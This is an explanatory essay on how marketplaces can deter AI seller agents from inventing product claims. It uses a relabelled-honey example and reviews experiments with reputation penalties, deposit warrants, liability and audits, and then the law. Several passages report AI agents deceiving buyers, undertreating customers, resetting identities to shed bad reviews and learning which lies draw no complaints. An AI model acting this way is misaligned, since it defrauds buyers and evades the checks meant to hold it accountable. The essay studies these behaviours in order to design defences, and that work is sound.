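A falling rating protects buyers even if the merchant keeps lying, but it would be better if the merchant stopped. Yang and colleagues tested whether a reflection step called SPARC would get it to stop. When a merchant's reputation fell, the software added a note telling the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and to reverse that change. The note did not mention honesty. In a second version, the merchant kept a reminder of the lesson for the rest of the run.

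The experiment compared four groups:

- Lying was free, and merchants got no note.
- Lying was free, and merchants got a bland note about organizing their work.
- Lying cost reputation and sales, and merchants got the bland note.
- Lying cost reputation and sales, and merchants got the SPARC note.

The bland note made almost no difference, with or without the penalty. With SPARC and the lasting reminder, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, compared with merchants who got the bland note and faced no penalty for lying. It fell by 17 and 34 points in the two closed models, which had made fewer false claims to begin with. Without the reminder, merchants started lying again once their ratings recovered.

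Explaining the rule in advance worked less well than SPARC. When the prompt in every round included the rule that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, many merchants repeated it in their reasoning, but about half of their added claims were still false, compared with between 6% and 31% with SPARC.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. That is plausible, but the penalty alone hardly changed their behaviour, and no group got the SPARC note without the penalty. The merchants may instead have been obeying the note, which told them to undo their last change. Also, because the note goes into the seller's own software, an owner who profits from false labels can stop the agent from reading it, even if a marketplace sends it with each drop in rating.

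### When buyers don't know they were misled

CARP depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues found that when misled buyers complained only 30% of the time, a perfectly calculating liar could mislead about 9% of buyers without a penalty. The mechanism failed when misled buyers' complaint rate fell close to τ.

False provenance is likely to fall in that range. Yang and colleagues call product claims credence qualities because the platform has only the seller's word for them, but their simulated buyers often discover when a claim is false. This is realistic for a jacket that isn't waterproof. Buyers of relabelled honey don't find out, so they should complain about as often as satisfied buyers, 5% of the time. The complaint rate is then 5% whether the seller misleads nobody or everybody, and the relabeller in the worked example rises to 4.1 stars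 along with the honest seller.

A few well-informed buyers wouldn't change this. Suppose 2% of the relabeller's customers discover the truth and all of them complain. Even if every jar is falsely labelled, the complaint rate rises only to about 7%. Raising *c* wouldn't help, because *c* multiplies zero as long as the rate stays below the forgiven 7.5%.

The penalty could fall on the wrong seller. Real honey from one valley may vary from year to year and set hard in the jar, while an industrial blend stays smooth. If 10% of the honest beekeeper's customers complain about hard honey, the beekeeper's rating drops from 4 stars to 3.8 while the relabeller's rises. Rivals could also trigger the penalty on purpose. An agent that bought six jars from a shop with 100 monthly sales and complained about each one would raise the shop's complaint rate from 5% to just over 10%, for $120. Yang and colleagues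 did not test merchants who work together and suggest this for later research.

Agents that learn from complaints may also learn which false claims don't draw them. If a merchant falsely adds "unbreakable jar" and "Alder Valley" to its listing, buyers will complain about broken jars. The merchant will drop the jar claim but keep the false origin, and its rating will recover. The experiment counted all false claims together, so it can't show whether this happened. But a marketplace that saw complaints fall after introducing such a penalty couldn't assume that its sellers had stopped inventing origins.

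The rule could still work if buyers had better information. If the marketplace emailed the beekeepers' association about a batch and learned that the supplier keeps no hives in the valley, it could tell all 500 buyers, and many would complain. But the marketplace could then lower the seller's rating itself, without waiting for complaints.

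## Deposits, liability and random audits

Buyers of mislabelled honey rarely complain, so penalties based on complaints rarely affect the sellers who relabel it. A marketplace could instead ask sellers for a deposit, called a warrant. A shop that sells "Alder Valley" honey would lose its deposit if somebody showed that the honey came from elsewhere.

### How a deposit separates true claims from false ones

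A warrant costs an honest seller little, because the marketplace returns the deposit. At 5% interest, a $40 deposit held for three months costs the seller 50 cents. A relabeller risks losing the whole $40. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is $20, which is more than the $12 that the false label adds, so the relabeller does better by selling the jar as plain honey.

If only honest sellers post deposits, a shopper can tell them from liars without knowing anything about honey. But this only works if shoppers refuse to pay $20 for a jar with the valley's name but no deposit. Otherwise, the relabeller can skip the deposit and still keep the $12.

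The harder a lie is to expose, the larger the deposit has to be. If *p* is the chance that a false claim costs the seller the deposit, the deposit must exceed the gain from lying divided by *p*. For a $12 gain, the deposit must be more than $24 when *p* is 50%, $120 when it is 10% and $1,200 when it is 1%. The working paper *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) uses a stricter rule, in which the deposit must exceed the whole profit on the false sale divided by *p*. A relabelled jar sells for $20 and costs $5, so the deposit would have to exceed $15 divided by *p*. The seller would then lose money on the lie on average, while the smaller deposit only makes lying less profitable than selling the jar as plain honey.

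A seller can escape a bad rating by opening a shop under a new name, but the new shop's claims need a new deposit. An AI agent that opens ten shops in an afternoon must fund ten deposits.

### A market of AI buyers and sellers

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated marketplace where language models both sell and buy. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers told the sellers that their only objective was profit and that they could advertise any quality, regardless of what they had made.

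In each round, a seller had $18 to spend on making good products, at $4 each, or poor ones, at $2. The platform charged buyers $8 for anything advertised as good and $3 for anything advertised as poor. A good product was worth $12 to a buyer and a poor one $4. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying, and could then rate the seller. In half the markets, sellers could also attach a warrant to a claim, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim. If it was false, the buyer received the seller's deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good.

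The seller's profit on each sale was

Π = *P*(advertised) − *C*(true) − δ × *E*(advertised),

where *P* is the price, *C* is the production cost and *E* is the deposit. δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a false claim and 0 otherwise.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, advertised as good | $4 | $4 |
| Poor product, advertised as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Poor product, advertised as good | $6 | −$4 |
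| Poor product, advertised as good, with a warrant and a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

Without a warrant, lying is the most profitable choice. With a warrant, lying earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars, where *p* is the chance of a challenge. This is less than the $4 earned by selling a good product honestly if *p* is above 1/4. Lying loses money only if *p* is above 3/4.

Lei and colleagues ran each kind of market five times and averaged the results.

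| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of deceptive sales fell from about 13% to 3%, and both sides ended up better off. Under ratings alone, sellers' written reasoning was mostly about repairing a damaged reputation, but with warrants it was mostly about quality and truthful marketing. Lei and colleagues conclude that the warrants changed the models' reasoning as well as their behavior.

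The mechanism may not have worked as the theory describes, though. The buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, so a seller who left the warrant off lost no customers. A seller who cared only about profit would have made nine poor products a round, advertised them all as good without warrants and earned $54, compared with $16 for making four good products and advertising them honestly. The reported totals add up only if each of the 14 remaining deceptive sales earned its seller the full $6, so no forfeited deposit appears in the accounts. Either those sellers skipped the warrant or nobody successfully challenged them.

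Deception therefore fell without any visible punishment. The instructions for the warrant markets may have nudged GPT-4o towards honesty, since they described honest and misleading claims at length and spelled out the penalty. A model that calculated more carefully might have noticed that it could lie without penalty. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this in their theoretical appendix, where warrants separate honest sellers from liars only if buyers reject claims of good quality that carry no warrant.

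The researchers also interviewed the sellers in the ratings-only markets. Every seller chose to sell poor products when asked to imagine that the current round was the last. In 63% of the interviews, sellers said they would reset their identity to clear bad reviews. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because each question offered only two answers, and in the question about resetting, the researchers told every seller that it had many bad reviews "due to your past fraudulent behavior", even if it had never cheated. But sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run.

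### Fees, debts and a price war

Lei and colleagues then put sellers under financial pressure by posting a message in the sellers' chat at the start of a run. One message was that platform fees had gone up, another was that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%, and a third was that an $8,400 loan payment was due within a week, with only $2,100 in the account.

| Message to sellers | Deceptive sales per run, ratings only | Deceptive sales per run, ratings and warrants |
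|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

With ratings alone, the kind of pressure made little difference. With warrants, deception almost disappeared in two of the three cases, but the price war largely cancelled that benefit. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war lowers margins, which reduces the advantage of being honest.

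That explanation is doubtful, because the messages changed what the sellers read but not the prices or costs in the simulation. The message about fees also described a severe squeeze on margins, with platform costs taking more than half of revenue, yet no seller in those warrant markets cheated. Chance could account for much of the difference, since the number of deceptive sales varied a lot between runs. In the price war with warrants, the average was 8.0 and the standard deviation was 7.8.

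The experiment also can't show whether pressure makes AI sellers lie more. Under ratings alone, the runs without pressure had far more deception (45.8 sales), but the sellers in those runs apparently couldn't message one another. The paper is inconsistent about this. Messaging may have changed sellers' behaviour more than the bad news did.

### Human buyers

An earlier experiment put human buyers in the same kind of market. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) recruited 250 people for about 5,000 rounds of sales. They report in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* that staked claims limited deception by AI sellers. Lei and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, describe those sellers as language models.

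The same team's working paper on truth warrants appears to cover the same experiment, with 250 people and 5,208 rounds. Its sellers were seven scripted bots, including one that always cheated and one that was always honest. Another, called the "politician", sold good products for two rounds and then poor ones until somebody bought one. Experiments with scripted sellers can show how people respond to warrants, but they provide little evidence of what a language model would do with money at stake.

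Half of the participants shopped in a market with ratings, and the other half in one that also had warrants. Each could buy up to three products a round. Warranted products cost 20% more, but participants still wanted them. Over seven rounds, warrants also led sellers to make their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier. This helps honest newcomers, such as a beekeeper with no reviews, who could offer a deposit in place of a track record.

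Yet the buyers did worse overall in the market with warrants. They had the same budget as the other group but paid more per item, so they bought 11.4% fewer products. Some also challenged true claims, hoping to win the deposit, and lost the fee. The paper's draft says false claims became less common, but a note beside that sentence says the result still needs statistical testing.

All challenges in this experiment went to what the paper calls an "oracle", a part of the software that stored the true quality of every product, but no such oracle exists for honey.

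### Experts who know more than their customers

Liability is an alternative to deposits that holds a seller responsible for bad results afterwards instead of taking money in advance. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compared liability with other rules in a game economists use to study credence goods. The players were four experts and four customers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

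Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. A customer who gets treated pays the price either way and gains $10 only if the problem is solved. A customer who stays away gets $1.60. An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (overtreatment), or giving the cheap one and charging for the expensive one (overcharging).

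Three sets of rules lead to different predictions if everyone is selfish and calculates correctly:

- With no rule, customers expect the cheap treatment at the higher of the two prices. At a price of $3 they have an even chance of gaining $10, so they expect to end up with $2 and still take part. Nobody fixes the big problems, and the eight players earn $12 in total.
- Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so experts can't overcharge. An expert can prove good faith by charging $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one. The profit is $1 either way, so there is no reason to choose the wrong one. Total income doubles to $24.
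- Under liability, experts have to solve the problem. They charge $5 whatever they do, and total income is again $24.

When the players met only once, liability was the only rule that attracted customers regardless of the experts' instructions. With no rule, customers went only to experts told to maximize the joint payoff, and those experts set prices so low that they lost money. GPT-5.1 cheated whenever it could if it had no stated objective or was told to maximize its own payoff.

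In longer games of 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most customers came back, but the cheating continued. Erlei and Meub compared these games with a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, in which people played both roles. The figures below are for markets where customers couldn't recognize an expert from one round to the next. The last column shows the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

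| Experts | Undertreatment, no rule | Undertreatment, verifiability | Possible gain achieved, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | almost 100% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own payoff | 100% | 97% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | under 1% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 95% |

Making treatments visible helped the humans but hardly changed the model's honesty. The AI customers looked at how low prices were and ignored what they implied about an expert's incentives, so an expert gained little by choosing prices that signalled good faith. The AI customers also concentrated on the cheapest offers. When customers could not see which treatment they received, an expert who attracted any customers served about three at a time, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

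Letting customers recognize experts slightly reduced cheating by the default model and raised total income, but total income fell when experts were told to maximize their own payoff. That fall may be due to chance, because these experts undertreated nearly everyone whether or not customers could recognize them, and prices only move money between experts and customers. The most likely cause is that one set of games happened to have more big problems than the other.

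Adding one sentence about fairness to the prompt had a larger effect than any of these rules except liability. But the shop's owner writes the prompt, and an owner who profits from false labels has no reason to include that sentence. Erlei and Meub cite earlier work in which human experts won customers by handing their decisions to an AI with a published objective. A honey shop could win customers the same way if shoppers could confirm that its agent used the published prompt.

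Both simulations suggest caution about remedies that depend on buyers reasoning well. A warrant works best when buyers distrust claims without one, and verifiability works when they understand markups. The AI buyers in these experiments did neither. Newer models may reason better, but liability worked even with careless buyers. The test favored liability, however, because the game's rules made undertreatment impossible, whereas a real law only threatens a penalty, and someone has to prove the lie first.

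### Random audits of the honey

Both deposits and liability need somebody to establish the truth after the sale. In TruthMarketTwin the buyer learns it for free, but a honey buyer never does, so a warrant on a valley of origin could sit unchallenged forever. The marketplace can solve this by checking some jars itself. The audit rate is the share of claims that it picks at random for a full check. Lying stops being profitable when

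audit rate × chance that the check catches a lie × penalty ≥ gain from the lie.

A seller gains $12 per jar by falsely labelling honey as valley honey. If the seller loses $600 for every jar that fails a check, and the check catches 90% of false jars, the audit rate has to be at least 12 / (0.9 × 600), or 2.2%, to cancel the expected gain. That is one jar in 45. If each check costs $80, auditing adds about $1.80 to the cost of every jar sold. An honest shop that makes $6 on a jar of valley honey could pay that and still make a profit. A $300 isotope test would raise the added cost to $6.67 per jar and wipe out the profit.

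The marketplace has to buy the jars anonymously, because an agent that recognized the auditor's address could send real valley honey there. The experiment in Gujarat showed that auditors must not depend on the seller for their income.

Random audits also let the marketplace estimate the base rate of fabrication, which it can't do from complaints or ratings. If it sells 100,000 jars and audits 2.2% of them, it gets about 2,200 results from jars that no seller selected.

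### If the seller vanishes or the test is weak

An audit rate of 2.2% is enough only if sellers who fail an audit pay the penalty. An agent could sell 500 jars in a week, transfer the money out and close the shop before the results arrive. If half of the sellers who fail are gone by then, the average penalty is only $300 and the audit rate has to double.

| Situation | Lies caught | Average penalty collected | Audit rate needed | Cost per jar sold, at $80 a check |
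|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every caught seller pays | 90% | $600 | 2.2% | $1.78 |
| Half of them vanish | 90% | $300 | 4.4% | $3.56 |
| Nine in ten vanish | 90% | $60 | 22% | $17.78 |
| The only penalty is a $20 refund | 90% | $20 | 67% | $53.33 |
| The test is weak | 30% | $600 | 6.7% | $5.33 |
| The test is weak and half vanish | 30% | $300 | 13% | $10.67 |

In the third and fourth rows, auditing costs more than the $12 premium, so shoppers would be better off buying plain honey. If a claim leaves no trace that a check could find, audits cannot catch a lie, however frequent they are.

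A deposit solves the problem of vanishing sellers, as long as the marketplace keeps the money until the audits are finished. But a $600 deposit on each of 500 jars would tie up $300,000, which few honey shops have. The shop could instead post a single deposit of $30,000 and lose all of it if any jar fails. The marketplace would then need to check only one jar from every four or five batches of 500. For each jar sold, the checks would cost less than 4 cents, and three months' interest on the deposit would add about 75 cents.

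A single deposit needs a limit on how much it covers, because the seller can lose it only once. An agent that listed 5,000 falsely labelled jars would gain $60,000 and could treat losing the $30,000 deposit as a business expense.

Large penalties also hurt honest sellers when tests wrongly fail genuine goods. If 5% of real valley jars fail the check, an honest shop facing a $600 penalty expects to lose 67 cents per jar. Raising the penalty and auditing proportionally less often keeps that average the same but makes the losses rarer and larger. With the $30,000 deposit, an honest beekeeper would have about a one in 90 chance per batch of losing the whole deposit.

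If a second, independent check before any penalty had the same error rates as the first, it would cut an honest shop's expected loss from 67 cents to about 4 cents, and the audit rate would only need to rise to 2.5%. It would have to be a different kind of check, such as asking the beekeepers' association, because a repeat of the isotope test would probably fail the same genuine jar again.

The calculation also assumes that someone on the seller's side weighs the expected penalty against the gain from lying. GPT-4o lied less in TruthMarketTwin than would have maximized its profit, and the merchants tested under the complaint-based penalty lied far more than was good for them. If an agent ignores penalties, audits will still catch some of its false labels, but its owner will have to restrain it.

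### What the law prohibits

The United States, Britain and the European Union ban false claims about where goods come from, whether a person or a machine writes the label.

| Place | False origin claims | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, and a separate rule covers "Made in USA" labels | An FTC rule has banned writing, selling and buying them since October 2024 |
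| Britain | The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading information about products, including their origin | The same act bans them and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them |
| European Union | The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about geographical origin | The same directive has banned them since 2022 |

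Since June 2026, EU rules have required labels on honey blends to list each country of origin and its share. This makes it harder for packers to obscure the origin with a phrase like "various countries", but naming the country doesn't show that honey came from a particular valley, and packers can still print false percentages.

The maximum penalties are high. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover (Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026). In the United States, knowingly breaking the rule on reviews can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

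The weak point of penalties is the low chance of being caught. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations in the first 18 months of its new powers and had imposed over £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. The latest targets include Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline. Local trading standards officers also check labels, but a small honey shop will probably go unchecked for years. If officials checked one jar in 10,000 with a test that catches 90% of lies, the penalty would have to exceed $133,000 per jar to offset a $12 gain from lying.

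### The Rytr order

Regulators could also act against the companies that make the writing tools. The FTC tried this with Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had a feature for generating reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. In December 2024 an order banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews.

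The commission cancelled that order by a vote of 2–0, with Rytr's consent. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) dates the decision to 22 December 2025. The government's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. But the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives a legal reason for the decision. The original complaint had not shown that Rytr broke the law. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review made with the tool, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit.

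The order lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

- The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

A company that sells a general-purpose shopkeeping agent would probably avoid the second, because such an agent has plenty of honest uses. The first is less clear, because Rytr's customers chose whether to publish what the tool wrote, while a seller's agent writes the label and puts the product on sale without asking anyone. If the agent invents the Moreno family, a court might decide that its developer supplied the deceptive material. The third would matter more once a developer had test results showing that its model invents origins under pressure.

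The FTC says it will continue to pursue those who use AI to break the law, so the order's cancellation does not protect a shop that publishes false reviews.

### Who answers when an agent lies unasked

Suppose the owner asked for a warm description and the agent invented the beekeeping family. In Britain the owner is responsible. The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) states that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible." The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer rules apply to AI agents as to any other product.

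A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

American law also focuses on the business. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone before ordering it to stop. But fines under the rule on reviews depend on what the company knew or should have known. An owner who never read the agent's listings could argue that they didn't know about the invented reviews. That argument would be weaker after the first complaint, and weaker still if the agent had logged a question to the owner about the missing origin.

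Criminal law is a poor fit when an agent lies without being asked to, because the owner didn't mean to deceive anybody and nobody can prosecute the agent. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but they won't help the honey buyer who paid $12 too much for a jar. They deal only with injury, damaged property and lost data.

Making the owner pay makes sense even when the owner did nothing deliberate, because the owner controls the agent's instructions and records. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) analyses delegation to AI agents as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose work it can't fully observe. An employer can deter a dishonest clerk by threatening dismissal, but an AI agent has no wages to lose, so the incentive has to apply to the owner.

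This requires an owner who can be found. Under the INFORM Consumers Act, American marketplaces have to verify the identity of sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue in a year. Larger marketplaces in the EU have to collect traders' names, addresses and payment details before letting them sell. An agent that spread 1,500 jars over ten shops would make about 150 sales in each, which is below the American threshold. A marketplace that demanded a deposit before the first sale wouldn't need to know who owned the shops.
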